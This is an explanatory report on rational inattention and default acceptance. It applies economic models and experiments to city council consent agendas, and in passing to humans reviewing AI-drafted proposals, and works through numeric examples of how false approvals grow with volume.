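# Approving more proposals than anyone can examine: rational inattention and default acceptance

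## What approval means when most proposals go unread

Many people and institutions have to approve or reject more proposals than they can examine. City councils vote on contracts, patent offices rule on applications, phone users agree to terms of service, and programmers grant or deny requests from AI coding agents, programs that write and run software and ask permission for some of their steps. All of them decide some proposals without reading them. Economists analyse this choice using the theory of *rational inattention*, which holds that people choose how much to find out before deciding by weighing the value of information against the effort of taking it in.

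The city council of Austin, Texas, met on May 21, 2026 with 82 numbered items on its agenda. *Action taken by the City Council* (City of Austin, 2026), the tentative official record, labels 49 of them "Approved on Consent", meaning they were on a list that the council adopts with a single motion. The list included an ordinance for up to $1 billion of water and wastewater bonds, wind power purchases of up to $340 million over ten years, a battery storage agreement worth up to $165 million, the settlement of a lawsuit against the city and a police officer, and a fee waiver for a banquet at the central library. The council approved 17 of the other items, postponed ten and rejected none; four were withdrawn and two needed no decision.

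Other meetings look much the same. Austin Council Tracker's *Thursday, May 28, 2026* (2026), an unofficial page based on transcripts, lists 109 items for the following week's session; 94 passed and none failed. The council of Fresno, California, adopted 23 of the 27 items on its consent calendar in a single 5–0 vote on August 13, according to draft minutes from the City of Fresno (2026). The City of Des Moines' *Consent Agenda* (2026), a one-page roll call from February, records one motion for the remaining items among 3 through 41.

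A resident of Austin can't tell from the record of the bond ordinance vote whether the council members studied the ordinance and found it sound or whether none of them opened the file. The difference matters more as the lists of proposals grow, and one reason to expect growth is that AI systems can draft proposals faster than people can read them.

### The terms

A *proposal* is any item put up for acceptance or refusal, such as a contract, a regulation, a filing, a command or a code change. An *approver* is the person or body whose acceptance a proposal needs, or whose objection would stop it. An approver therefore doesn't have to explicitly accept a proposal. For example, a legislature that has some weeks to annul a new regulation is the approver of that regulation even if no one there reads it.

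The *default* is what happens to a proposal that nobody examines. It passes under *default acceptance* and fails under *default refusal*. Either a rule or the approver's own practice can set the default. Although a city council formally decides nothing without a motion and a vote, a consent list makes acceptance the default. Under the notice at the head of the agenda for the City of Austin's *May 28, 2026 Austin City Council Regular Meeting* (2026), the council may decide every item on the list with one motion, without separate discussion unless a member wants it. An unexamined item therefore passes with the rest unless a member uses what this report calls a *pull right*, the right to take an item off the list and have the council debate it separately.

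A *false approval* is the acceptance of a proposal that the approver would have refused after full examination. The standard is the approver's own judgment, so a contract that residents hate is not a false approval if the council would have backed it after a week of study. A sound contract that the council passed unread is not one either. The *base rate* is the share of incoming proposals that are bad in this sense, and it limits how many false approvals an approver can make. If two proposals in a thousand are bad, an approver who accepts all thousand unread makes two false approvals, compared with two hundred if two hundred are bad.

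### Why not reading can be a sound choice

Herbert Simon wrote in 1971 that "a wealth of information creates a poverty of attention". The economist Christopher Sims expressed this idea mathematically in work published in 2003. He modelled a person who has a limited capacity for processing information and must choose how to divide it among several changing quantities. He wanted to explain, among other things, why economic behaviour responds slowly to changes that anyone could in principle observe.

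*Rational Inattention* (Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt, 2021), a review of the literature that followed Sims's work, distinguishes the theory from older models of imperfect information. Many of those models gave people a fixed, imprecise signal. In Sims's approach, all information is available, but absorbing it takes attention. People therefore choose which questions to ask and how precise an answer to seek, and so which mistakes they are willing to make.

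The review's simplest example is an employer who must hire or reject an applicant of unknown quality. The employer learns only enough to judge whether the applicant clears the bar, because knowing by how much would not change the decision. The employer rarely rejects an outstanding applicant or hires a terrible one, and most errors involve applicants near the bar, where they do little harm. If applicants look good enough on average before any inquiry, the employer hires without inquiring, and if they look bad enough, the employer rejects them without inquiring.

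A council member who believes that city staff seldom send up a bad purchasing contract is in much the same position. The May 21 list in Austin included up to $3.8 million for steel posts and sign hardware. Spending an evening on that contract would probably have confirmed what she already thought and used up some of her *attention budget*, the total information that an approver can take in over a period. She could have spent the evening on another item on the agenda, a 45-year development agreement for some 2,614 acres at the city's edge, which the council amended before approving. The *price of attention* is what an approver gives up to take in one more unit of information. With a fixed budget, it rises as the number of proposals grows.

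Leaving a proposal unread is sound only relative to the approver's beliefs and stakes, and either can be a poor guide for everyone else. Maćkowiak and colleagues observe that people pay little attention to political facts when they have little personally at stake. A council member bears a tiny part of the loss from a bad contract, so leaving it unread may be reasonable for her and expensive for the city. Maćkowiak and colleagues also note that the model works just as well with a mistaken prior belief, but that the mistake does more harm because it distorts what a person chooses to look at as well as what the person concludes. An approver who wrongly thinks nearly all proposals are good stops reading them, and so loses the most direct way of discovering the mistake.

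One conjecture in the review is that the theory best describes repeated decisions with plenty of information available, like those of a personnel manager who goes through hundreds of CVs a day and knows which lines to look at. It would fit less well when the decision is new and quick, as for a driver when the car in front bursts a tyre. A council approving its thirtieth maintenance contract is closer to the manager, but one considering its first proposal of an unfamiliar type may be closer to the driver.

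### Fatigue, habit and over-trust

An approver may also pass proposals unread without weighing whether reading them is worth the effort. A fatigued approver means to read item 70 as closely as item 3 but no longer can. An approver acting from habit has said yes so often that they approve on seeing a request, before thinking about its content. An approver who over-trusts machines believes that the software that wrote or checked the proposal makes fewer errors than it does.

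Rational inattention, habit, fatigue and over-trust in the software all look alike in a log of decisions. One way to tell them apart is to ask what the approver would do if the stakes of a single item rose sharply and visibly. A rationally inattentive approver would examine that item, because information about it is now worth more. A habitual approver would approve it with the rest. A tired approver might try to read it and do so badly, while someone who over-trusts the software might notice the stakes and still see no reason to check.

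These causes have different remedies. Shorter sessions help a tired approver. Changing the form of the request, or requiring an answer that depends on its content, can interrupt a habit, and a record of the software's past errors can reduce over-trust. None of this would do much about rational inattention, because an approver who is rested, alert and correctly informed would still leave most of the pile unread. An easier way to learn what matters in a proposal, a larger personal stake in avoiding false approvals, or fewer proposals could change that choice. Without those changes, a *triage rule*, which decides which proposals get close, light or no examination, can at least direct attention to the proposals where reading does the most good.

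Rational inattention is hard to distinguish from habit and over-trust in some cases. Maćkowiak and colleagues defend the assumption of optimal choice by suggesting that a person works out a good strategy once and then applies it many times with little further effort. Habits can begin the same way. If the base rate of bad proposals rises from one in a thousand to one in ten, and the approver could know this but goes on as before, the strategy has become a habit. Over-trust, in the model's terms, is a wrong prior belief. Calling an unread approval rational therefore requires evidence about what the approver believed and whether that belief was sound.

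### Why a high approval rate proves little

Write *b* for the base rate, *m* for the share of bad proposals that get through and *g* for the share of good ones that get through. The approval rate is then

*b* × *m* + (1 − *b*) × *g*

The approval rate is one observed number that has to be used in place of three unknown ones. If 20 of a thousand proposals are bad, a perfect examiner refuses those 20 and approves 98%. Someone who refuses 20 at random also approves 98%, but on average lets through more than 19 of the bad ones.

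A high approval rate may simply mean that the proposals are good. It may also mean that someone examined them earlier, and there is plenty of evidence of this in Austin. The May 28 agenda attaches a staff recommendation to nearly every item, and some items also have fiscal notes and the views of the water and wastewater commission. The city posted these papers a week before the vote. For the May 21 meeting, the City of Austin (2026) published a file of council questions and answers, so some members had asked about some items. Staff and commissions also change proposals before the council votes on them. When a landowner wanted zoning for liquor sales on a stretch of road in south Austin, staff recommended granting it with conditions, a commission amended the proposal further, and the council approved it.

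Proposals that run into trouble tend to be postponed or withdrawn rather than refused. On May 21 the council postponed a rezoning on East Cesar Chavez Street that staff wanted to deny, the planning commission wanted to grant and opponents had petitioned against. A plan for gas-fired peaker plants, which run when demand for electricity is high, was on the agenda of the City of Austin's *May 19, 2026 Austin City Council Work Session* (2026) but was withdrawn from the May 21 agenda. Of the 82 items, 14 were withdrawn or postponed, and an approval rate that leaves them out overstates how often proposals succeed.

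A proposal can pass "without objection" even after a real argument. According to Austin Council Tracker, before the May 28 consent vote two speakers urged the council to delay a gas company's ten-year franchise, and a council member said the deal was not great but was the best realistically achievable. The franchise then passed with the rest of the consent list.

Sometimes an approver notices a proposal but lacks the power to refuse it. In Treasure Island, Florida, according to The Gabber's *Treasure Island Waives Rule, Reapproves Disputed Legal Bill*, a commissioner asked to pull a $16,480 legal bill from the consent agenda. The commission's rules let any member do this without a second or a vote, but the commission approved the whole list, including the bill, three to two.

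Sometimes nobody examined an approved proposal, or nobody examined it closely enough. The Sebastopol Times' *The Consent Calendar Conundrum* reports that two council members in Sebastopol, California, thought they were only acknowledging receipt of a document when the council was approving changes to the city's protocols on federal immigration enforcement.

### Four checks

Distinguishing these explanations requires evidence beyond the approval rate, most obviously the time spent on each item. An approver who spent four seconds on a forty-page contract did not read it, but one who spent an hour may have read the wrong pages. Averages also mislead, because a sensible approver spends more time on some items than others, and a practised one can learn a good deal from a glance at the right line.

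What happens to bad proposals is more informative. An auditor can estimate *m*, the share of bad proposals that get approved, by planting known bad proposals among the real ones and counting how many pass. If 40 of 50 pass, *m* is about 0.8, and multiplying it by the base rate of bad proposals and the total number of proposals gives the expected number of false approvals. The estimate holds only if the planted proposals look like the real ones and the approver cannot tell that a test is under way. Where nobody has run such a test, bad proposals discovered after approval can serve as a weaker substitute, since they include only the errors that somebody noticed.

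Changes in volume are also informative. If an approver examines every proposal, doubling the number should lengthen the queue, require more staff, or leave less time for each. If volume doubles while turnaround, staffing and approval rate stay the same, either the approver had a lot of slack or the approvals never depended on close reading. This comparison needs some care, because the new proposals may be better or worse than the old ones.

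The last check is who else examined the item and whether they did so independently. A commission that reads only the staff's summary adds little to the staff's review. When there are several examiners, each may also check less carefully because they expect another to catch any errors, so a proposal with four signatures can get less scrutiny than one with a single signature.

### Which way volume pushes

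Suppose an approver can examine 20 proposals at a meeting, picks them at random and judges them without error, and that 5% of all proposals are bad. Under default acceptance, the proposals left unexamined are approved. With 40 on the agenda, 20 are approved this way, and about one of them is bad. With 80 on the agenda, 60 are approved this way, and about three are bad. Doubling the volume triples the false approvals, although the approver is just as careful as before. A real approver would focus on suspicious proposals, which would reduce false approvals, but their number would still rise with volume as long as the attention budget stays fixed.

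If the same calculation assumes default refusal, no unread proposal is approved, so there are no false approvals, and the number of sound proposals refused unread rises from 19 to 57. An employer who rejects a whole class of applicants without opening their files is practicing default refusal. More volume therefore increases rubber-stamping only where unread proposals are approved. Where the approver's practice sets the default and no rule fixes it, added volume can change the default to refusal if the extra proposals are bad enough to make refusing unread ones the better choice. The harm from default refusal is also harder to see, because a bad contract that was approved may lead to a lawsuit or a newspaper story, whereas a good one refused unread usually leaves no evidence.

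## When it is rational to approve without looking

The calculation at the end of the last section assumed that an approver picks 20 proposals at random and judges each one perfectly. Real approvers choose what to look at and how closely. In *Rational Inattention to Discrete Choices* (2015), Matějka and McKay worked out the best way to make that choice. Their model can be used to calculate how much effort attention must take before an approver should stop reading altogether, and how many bad proposals get through before that point.

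### The accept-or-refuse model

Matějka and McKay consider a person who must choose one of several actions without knowing how much each is worth, and who can first spend effort studying them. An approver can either accept a proposal, which yields its value, *v*, or refuse it, which yields 0. The approver doesn't know *v* in advance. A bad proposal is one with a negative *v*.

The approver starts with a belief about how common proposals of each worth are, learns something about the one at hand, and accepts it if its expected worth is then positive. Matějka and McKay prove that the best plan never separates two findings that lead to the same decision, because the approver would spend attention on a distinction that doesn't affect the decision. The approver therefore needs at most two findings, one that leads to acceptance and one that leads to refusal. The plan can be described by the probability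 *p*(*v*) that the approver accepts a proposal of each possible worth *v*.

To put a cost on finding out, the model uses *entropy*, a measure of uncertainty that Claude Shannon introduced in information theory. It is the average of −ln(probability) over everything that might turn out to be true. If 3% of proposals are bad, the entropy of the question "is this one bad?" is

−0.97 × ln 0.97 − 0.03 × ln 0.03 ≈ 0.135

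Information is measured in *nats*, named after the natural logarithm in the formula. The result of a fair coin toss carries ln 2 ≈ 0.69 nats, which is one bit, so a nat is about 1.44 bits. The information an approver takes in is the average amount by which the examination reduces entropy, and each nat lowers the approver's payoff by λ, in the same units as *v*. Maćkowiak and colleagues explain that this measure of information is proportional to the number of questions a person needs to ask if they can ask the best possible ones. It therefore depends on what the approver learns about the verdict, not on the number of pages. An hour spent reading a long contract that turns out exactly as expected may yield very few nats.

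The approver chooses the probabilities *p*(*v*) to make average worth, minus λ times the information taken in, as large as possible. Write *P* for the overall acceptance rate, the average of *p*(*v*) over all proposals. Setting the derivative to zero for each *v* gives

*p*(*v*) / (1 − *p*(*v*)) = *P* / (1 − *P*) × exp(*v*/λ)

The left side is the odds of accepting a proposal worth *v*. They equal the odds of accepting a proposal about which the approver has learned nothing, multiplied by a factor that depends on this proposal's real worth. Solving for *p*(*v*) gives the usual form of the result:

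*p*(*v*) = *P*·exp(*v*/λ) / (*P*·exp(*v*/λ) + 1 − *P*)

Suppose an approver accepts 90% of all proposals. A proposal worth exactly 0 then has a 90% chance of passing, one worth −λ has a 77% chance, and one worth −3λ still has a 31% chance. When attention is hard to spare, λ is large, so a proposal worth −3λ can be very bad. It would be much less likely to pass if the approver accepted only half of all proposals, because the odds of accepting each one are proportional to *P*/(1 − *P*), where *P* is the overall acceptance rate and reflects what the approver expects of the whole pool. Matějka and McKay also show that if an approver's beliefs about an action improve in every respect, the approver becomes more likely to take it. Good proposals in the pool therefore make the bad ones more likely to pass.

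### When reading stops paying

The formula leaves one thing open. It doesn't determine *P*, and an approver who accepts everything (*P* = 1) satisfies it at any price of attention. Caplin, Dean and Leahy (2016), in *Rational Inattention, Optimal Consideration Sets and Stochastic Choice*, supplied the missing condition. They put the formula back into the approver's objective, which leaves a single number to choose, the *P* that maximises

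λ × E[ln(*P*·exp(*v*/λ) + 1 − *P*)]

where E[ ] stands for the average over all proposals. This expression has a single peak as *P* runs from 0 to 1. To find out whether the peak lies at *P* = 1, where the approver accepts everything unread, take the slope there. It equals λ × (1 − E[exp(−*v*/λ)]). If the slope is zero or positive, the approver can't gain by refusing even a few proposals, so unread acceptance is best when

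E[exp(−*v*/λ)] ≤ 1

At the other end, where *P* = 0, the same reasoning gives the condition for refusing everything unread:

E[exp(*v*/λ)] ≤ 1

For a good proposal, exp(−*v*/λ) is a little below 1. For a bad one, it is above 1 and grows very quickly as the proposal gets worse. The average of exp(−*v*/λ) stays at or below 1 only if bad proposals are rare or mild enough, or if λ is large enough to shrink the differences between proposals. A positive average worth is necessary but not sufficient for accepting proposals unread, because an approver who expects to gain from every unread proposal may still do better by reading some of them.

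### A pool with 3% bad proposals

If 97% of the proposals in a pool are worth +1 and 3% are worth −20, approving one unread yields 0.97 × 1 − 0.03 × 20 = +0.37 on average. These might be routine purchasing contracts, most of them slightly better than no contract and a few of them expensive mistakes.

With λ = 20, the test for unread acceptance gives 0.97 × exp(−0.05) + 0.03 × exp(1) = 0.923 + 0.082 = 1.004, which is just above 1, so a little reading is still worthwhile. With λ = 25 it gives 0.932 + 0.067 = 0.999, and reading is no longer worthwhile. The result equals 1 when λ is about 23.3. When each nat of attention reduces the payoff by more than that, the best policy is to approve everything unread, including the 3% of proposals that each lose 20.

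The threshold depends heavily on the base rate of bad proposals. If only 1% are bad, the approver should stop reading and approve everything once λ reaches about 7.8, a third of the earlier threshold. If 10% are bad, an unread approval loses 1.1 on average, so the approver should stop reading and refuse everything once λ passes about 11.4. The best default switches from acceptance to refusal where the average worth of a proposal crosses zero, which in this example happens at a base rate of one in 21, or 4.8%.

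These thresholds depend on how much the outcomes matter to the approver personally. A council member who bears a hundredth of each contract's gain or loss should stop reading at a hundredth of the price, 0.23 rather than 23.3.

### The same attention spread over more proposals

So far λ has been constant, as though the approver could always give more attention on the same terms. Most approvers have a roughly fixed number of hours, like the limited capacity in Sims's model. λ is then the value to the approver of one more nat of information, and the model shows how steeply that value rises with the volume of proposals.

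Suppose the approver can take in 4.5 nats in a period. To settle the verdict on 100 proposals with certainty would take 13.5 nats, so the budget covers a third of that. Because the proposals look alike beforehand, the best plan spreads the budget evenly. Solving the model for three volumes gives these results:

| Proposals | λ | Bad proposals | Bad ones approved | Good ones refused | Total value | Value if all pass unread |
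|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 3 | 0.3 (10%) | 12 | 79 | 37 |
| 310 | 10 | 9.3 | 3.8 (41%) | 45 | 179 | 115 |
| 3,300 | 20 | 99 | 86 (87%) | 155 | 1,318 | 1,221 |

One can check the first row by hand. With λ = 5, the approver accepts 85.3% of proposals overall. For a bad proposal, exp(−20/5) is 0.018, so its chance of passing is 0.853 × 0.018 divided by (0.853 × 0.018 + 0.147), or about 0.096. The same calculation gives a good proposal a 0.876 chance. Per 100 proposals, the approver rejects about 12 good ones and stops nearly three bad ones, which is worthwhile because a false approval does twenty times as much harm as a wrong refusal.

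Between the first row and the last, volume rises 33-fold, false approvals rise about 300-fold, and total value rises from 79 to 1,318. Even when the approver hardly looks at it, each additional proposal adds about 0.57 in value at a volume of 100, 0.43 at 310 and 0.37 at 3,300. An approver who counts only total value therefore has no reason to object to the extra volume, though someone who watches only false approvals would be right to say the process is collapsing.

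The remaining reading also adds more value in total as volume grows, because there are more bad proposals to catch. Compared with approving everything unread, it adds 42 with 100 proposals, 64 with 310 and about 97 with 3,300. The gain can't exceed 4.5 nats × 23.3 per nat, or about 105. With a fixed budget, λ (the value of one more nat of attention) rises towards 23.3 but never reaches it, so the approver always reads a little. An approver whose attention is worth more than 23.3 per nat elsewhere would approve everything unread.

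These figures depend on two assumptions, both favourable to the approver. The first is that the approver correctly estimates the loss from a bad proposal. If that loss is really 40 but the approver believes it is 20, the behaviour in the last row produces a net loss of about 410 instead of a gain of 1,318. This mistake does more damage as volume grows. At 100 proposals it would have made the result worse by only about 6, because the approver was catching nine in ten bad proposals.

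The second is that the approver can learn a tiny amount about every proposal, about 0.0014 nats each in the last row. An approver who can only read proposals in full, at 0.135 nats each, gets through 33 of them. Picking those 33 at random would let through about 2 of 3 bad proposals at the lowest volume, 8.3 of 9.3 at the middle one and 98 of 99 at the highest. The gap is widest at the lowest volume, where well-chosen questions cut false approvals from 2 to 0.3. How close a real approver comes to the table's results depends on whether a quick look gives any sign of where the trouble is. A summary page that lists unusual clauses would help, but one written to make every proposal look the same would remove the advantage.

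### Unequal stakes

Real proposals differ in size. Multiplying a proposal's gain and loss by the same number has exactly the same effect in the formula as dividing λ by that number, so the results above carry over directly. If one more nat is worth 10 to an approver across the whole agenda, and 3% of the proposals in every class are bad, then:

| Stakes (gain / loss) | Unread once λ exceeds | Bad ones that pass at λ = 10 |
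|---|---|---|
| +0.4 / −8 | 9.3 | all |
| +0.5 / −10 | 11.7 | 87% |
| +1 / −20 | 23.3 | 41% |
| +2 / −40 | 46.7 | 10% |

As attention becomes scarcer, the smallest proposals are the first to go unexamined, followed by the next smallest. *Choice Simplification* (Kőszegi and Matějka, 2020) derives the general form of this pattern for a person deciding how to spend money on many goods while uncertain what each is worth. The person learns first about whatever would do the most harm if misjudged, reduces that uncertainty to a level that depends on how scarce attention is, and learns nothing about matters below a cut-off in importance. When attention becomes scarcer, responses to the most important matters weaken proportionally less than responses to the others.

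In their results, people also simplify the question they ask. A consumer choosing among close substitutes, such as a film and a play, thinks about which is better and leaves total spending on entertainment fixed. To extrapolate from household spending, a committee dividing a grant fund might compare the applications with one another and never reconsider the size of the fund. It would then be approving the total without examining it, and a record of items read wouldn't reveal this, because the committee did read every application.

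If approvers cut back their attention to small items first, a count of false approvals overstates the harm, since most of them involve items where a mistake does little damage. But the approver has to know the stakes before reading. On a consent list, the title and dollar figure give some indication of the stakes, though a less reliable one for an item whose cost is in a clause on page 30. A proposer who knows the cut-off for examination also has a reason to keep proposals under it, and any rule for choosing what to examine has to anticipate this.

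### Who decides when the approver doesn't look

Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a superior and a subordinate each put effort into learning which of several projects are good. If the superior learns, she picks the project she likes best. If only the subordinate learns, the superior accepts the subordinate's recommendation, because choosing blindly would be worse. The subordinate then has real authority, although the superior could have overruled the choice.

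If the superior learns the answer with probability *s* and the subordinate with probability *t*, the subordinate in effect decides with probability (1 − *s*) × *t*. With *s* at 80% and *t* at 50%, the subordinate decides 10% of the time. If the superior is overloaded and *s* is only 20%, that rises to 40%. Subordinates also work harder at finding projects when they expect fewer to be overruled, which raises *t*. If *t* rises to 70%, the subordinate decides 56% of the time.

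Aghion and Tirole counted overload among the conditions that increase a subordinate's real authority, along with urgent decisions and a superior's reputation for leniency. They also saw a benefit in it, because a superior with too much to oversee can't interfere much, and subordinates who know this show more initiative. An organisation may therefore gain from giving a manager more people than she can supervise closely. It also loses control, but the loss is smaller the more the subordinate's preferred project also benefits the superior.

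The model of attention treats the base rate of bad proposals as given. In Aghion and Tirole's account, that rate depends partly on how closely the proposer's interests match the approver's. When Austin's council members don't read the file, the staff recommendation is in practice the decision, and it is a good one to the extent that the staff want what the council would want after studying it. Given the pecking order above, proposers gain control first over small, routine items and last over items that everyone knows are important.

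### What a faster proposer changes

When AI systems draft the proposals, the most obvious change is that there are more of them, and the fixed-budget example shows the effect of that increase alone. A faster proposer may also be a better one, which would lower the base rate of bad proposals. A lower base rate has two opposing effects.

Suppose the approver's attention budget stays at 4.5 nats while the pool grows from 100 proposals, 3% of them bad, to 1,000 proposals, 1% of them bad. On average, 0.3 of the 3 bad proposals pass in the smaller pool, and 7.6 of the 10 pass in the larger one. The proposer has cut its error rate by two thirds, but false approvals have risen about 26-fold. If the error rate had stayed at 3%, about 21 of 30 bad proposals would have passed at the higher volume, so the improvement did prevent many false approvals. Better proposals mean that fewer errors reach the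 approver, but they also give the approver less reason to look, so a larger share of those errors gets through.

A low base rate of bad proposals is also hard to check from experience. An approver who carefully reads 30 proposals will find nothing wrong 40% of the time if 3% of proposals are bad, and 74% of the time if 1% are. After 30 clean proposals, the approver still can't confidently tell which rate is right, although the rate greatly affects how much effort reading a proposal is worth.

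Errors that share a cause change the calculation more than either volume or quality. A system that drafts a hundred contracts from the same faulty instruction may repeat one mistake in all of them, whereas a hundred people drafting one contract each make mostly separate mistakes. Suppose a batch of 100 is entirely bad with probability 3% and entirely good otherwise. The average number of bad proposals per batch is still three, but one verdict now applies to all 100, so the stakes of checking are 100 times higher. An approver who knows this should keep checking until attention costs more than about 2,300 per nat, while one who thinks the proposals are unrelated stops at 23.3. The second approver sees nothing wrong in 97 batches out of 100 and approves a hundred bad proposals in each of the other three.

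When errors share a cause, attention is therefore more valuable if the approver uses it to test how the proposer handles a type of instruction, but not if the approver keeps treating each item as a separate case. Kőszegi and Matějka's result implies that the approver should learn about whatever would be most harmful to misjudge, which may be a feature of the whole batch that can't be seen in any single file. Most real batches will contain some errors that share a cause and some that don't.

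### What happened when people had a good default

*Defaults and Attention* (Caplin and Martin, 2012) tested the central prediction, that people stop looking when the default is good. In a laboratory, 53 New York University students each completed 36 rounds. Each round showed three options, each a sum of twenty whole numbers between −18 and 18 written out in words, and students had to pick the one with the highest total. They had no calculator and no time limit. The first option was already selected, and pressing "Finished" accepted it. Three of the 36 rounds counted for payment, at $8 for a best choice and $4 otherwise, so choosing the best option in any one round raised expected pay by about 33 cents.

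The students knew how likely the preselected option was to be the best of the three. The chance was 33% in one block of rounds, the same as for each of the other options, and 40% and 50% in the other blocks. Caplin and Martin measured attention by how long students took to answer. In the 33% block, students who answered within about eight seconds did no better than the default, so the researchers counted every round that short as inattentive.

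| Chance that the default was best | Inattentive rounds | Default chosen when inattentive | Best option chosen, all rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 31% | 55% | 55% |
| 40% | 38% | 83% | 55% |
| 50% | 49% | 95% | 58% |

A better default led more students to choose without looking, and those students took the default almost every time. Overall accuracy hardly changed, and none of the differences between blocks was statistically significant. The benefit of a better default was saved effort. Students who looked found the best option in 63% to 67% of rounds. Their advantage over those who didn't look shrank from 26 percentage points in the 33% block to 20 points in the 50% block. At 33 cents a round, that was a drop from about 9 cents to 7. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of looking, since the students who chose to look may have been better at sums.

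In Caplin and Martin's model, a good default can make decisions worse. The first moments of effort bring little benefit, so people tend to either think the choice through or not think about it at all. People whose attention costs fall in a middle range think when the default is random but accept a good default without thinking, and they choose worse as a result. They are still better off by their own accounting, because they value the effort they saved.

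The researchers ran a further experiment with 42 students and nothing preselected. When each option had an equal chance of being best, students chose without looking in 24% of rounds, compared with 31% when a worthless default was already ticked. The theory predicts no difference, because students had the same information in both cases, but having to make an active choice made some of them look. These results come from a working paper in which students solved puzzles for small sums, so they are better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size outside the laboratory.

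### Where entropy costs fail

Dean and Neligh (2018), in *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention*, tested the cost formula itself. Subjects looked at a screen of 100 red and blue balls and chose between actions whose payoff depended on how many were red. They could count for as long as they liked. In one experiment, described in an earlier draft (Dean and Neligh 2017), either 49 or 51 of the balls were red. A correct answer earned between 5 and 95 points, and each point added one percentage point to the chance of winning $40.

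In Dean and Neligh's experiment, subjects were right 67% of the time for the smallest reward, 5 points, and 75% for the largest, 95 points. The choices of 81% of the 52 subjects were compatible with some cost of attention, but accuracy rose far less than entropy costs predict. Under the accept-or-refuse formula, odds of 2 to 1 at 5 points should become more than 500,000 to 1 at 95 points. Averaging over people with very different costs could explain part of that gap, so Dean and Neligh also compared each subject's accuracy across pairs of reward levels. Accuracy rose significantly more slowly than the formula allows in 66 of the 221 comparisons and faster in 8.

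Kőszegi and Matějka read the 2017 results as evidence that the cost of attention rises faster than entropy, so each additional nat spent on the same item costs more than the last. If approvers are like these subjects, large proposals would get less extra scrutiny than the table of unequal stakes implies, and more bad ones would pass, while small proposals would keep a little attention for longer.

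Another of Dean and Neligh's experiments comes close to an approver facing rare bad proposals. The screen held either 47 or 53 red balls, a right answer earned $10, and subjects knew how likely each case was. When the two cases were equally likely, the 54 subjects wrongly chose the answer for one case in 29% of the rounds in which the other held. As the other case became rarer, that error rate rose:

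| How often the rarer case came up | Errors when it did |
|---|---|
| 50% | 29% |
| 40% | 38% |
| 25% | 40% |
| 15% | 51% |

Subjects adjusted to the odds much as the theory predicts and used the information they had sensibly, but they didn't stop looking as cleanly as it predicts. Entropy costs imply that some subjects, judging by their accuracy when the cases were equally likely, should have ignored the screen altogether once one case became common enough. Between 27% and 35% of those subjects always gave the common answer, compared with 13% or fewer of the subjects predicted to keep looking.

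In another experiment, with 23 subjects, accuracy depended on how far the number of red balls was from the dividing line of 50. Subjects found it easier to tell 60 from 50 than 51 from 50, although the payoffs were the same. Entropy costs can't explain this, because the formula gives two proposals with the same worth the same chance of passing. A contract with a glaring defect and one whose equally expensive defect sits in a cross-reference have the same *v*, but an approver who is short of time will catch the glaring one far more often. False approvals will therefore contain more of the subtle errors than the formula predicts. *Discrete Choice and Rational Inattention* (Fosgerau, Melo and colleagues, 2020) showed that other measures of information cost lead to other choice formulas, so the idea that people choose what to attend to doesn't depend on entropy. The version that Dean and Neligh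 published in 2023 also concluded that people adjust attention to incentives, but not in the way that costs proportional to entropy predict.

A difference between the ball task and Caplin and Martin's sums may explain why the students dropped out so much more completely. A glance at a screen of coloured balls gives some information for almost no effort, but a column of numbers written in words gives none until the reader has worked through a good part of it. Long legal documents are more like the sums, so approvers who deal with them may be more likely to skip whole items than to skim everything. Reviewers of short, familiar requests may be more likely to skim everything.

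### Time pressure and misjudged effort

*A Check for Rational Inattention* (Howard, 2024) tests how well people divide their attention, using millions of moves from online chess, where a player who thinks longer about one move has less time for later ones. Highly skilled players balanced current and later moves almost exactly as the theory requires. Weaker players spent too long on individual moves, and having less time led to departures from the optimum. An experienced approver with a manageable list may therefore come close to the model, but is likely to do worse than it predicts if the list doubles and the time available stays the same.

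In *Is Attention Produced Optimally?*, Bronchetti, Kessler and colleagues (2023) measured how much people would pay to make a task easier as the reward for accuracy rose. People offered more, but the increase was smaller than it would have been if they had understood how much effort attention takes them, and practice with feedback didn't reliably correct this. If the result carries over to approvers, they will undervalue tools that make proposals easier to read, especially where the stakes have recently grown.

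### Rare targets

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner measured how often people miss things that rarely appear. Volunteers looked for a tool among other objects on cluttered screens, a rough imitation of baggage screening. They missed 7% of the tools when half the screens contained one, 16% when one screen in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

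Researchers have since disagreed about the cause. In *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search*, Mathias Fleck and Stephen Mitroff (2007) let people correct their last answer and found that most of the extra misses disappeared, which suggested that people had fallen into a rhythm of answering "no" and pressed the key too early. The effect survived such corrections in harder searches. In *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks*, Wolfe and colleagues (2007) found it again with simulated luggage scans. People could still tell targets from other objects about as well as before, and the extra misses came mainly from wanting stronger evidence before reporting a target. The term *P*/(1 − *P*) has the same effect in the accept-or-refuse formula, where a high acceptance rate means that only strong signs of trouble lead to a refusal.

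Asking for stronger evidence when targets are rare is reasonable if a miss and a false alarm do about equal harm, but in screening for weapons or cancer a miss is worse. Karla Evans, Robyn Birdwell and Jeremy Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped known cancer cases into the normal workload of a breast-screening practice, where cancer is rare, and radiologists missed 30% of them. Radiologists missed 12% of the same cases in a session where half the images showed cancer. Telling people to be more careful did little in the 2007 experiments. Short bursts of practice in which targets were common and people learned of each mistake at once did reduce misses, and the improvement lasted when targets became rare again.

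## Consent agendas and laws that pass unless someone objects

The students in Caplin and Martin's experiment could accept a preselected answer without looking at it. Members of many public bodies can do the same with proposals. A city council passes whatever stays on its consent list, ministers in the Council of the European Union adopt laws in batches, and most regulations that British ministers lay before Parliament remain law unless one of its two Houses votes against them. These bodies rarely refuse such proposals. How much of this is due to inattention depends on who examined the proposals beforehand and whether objectors could have stopped them.

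### Who writes the consent list

City staff usually make the first decision about what a council will examine. MRSC, a nonprofit that advises local governments in Washington State, describes the process in *Understanding the Consent Agenda in Local Government Meetings*. The person who normally prepares the agenda (the clerk, the administrator or the chair) chooses the consent items, numbers them and sends members the list with its supporting papers. MRSC recommends publishing all of this at least a week before the meeting.

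At the meeting, the chair goes through the list and asks whether anyone wants to take an item off. A member can pull an item for any reason, such as to ask a question, start a debate or record a vote against it. MRSC recommends letting any member do this without a second or a vote. The council then approves everything left on the list in a single vote and takes up the pulled items straight away or later in the meeting.

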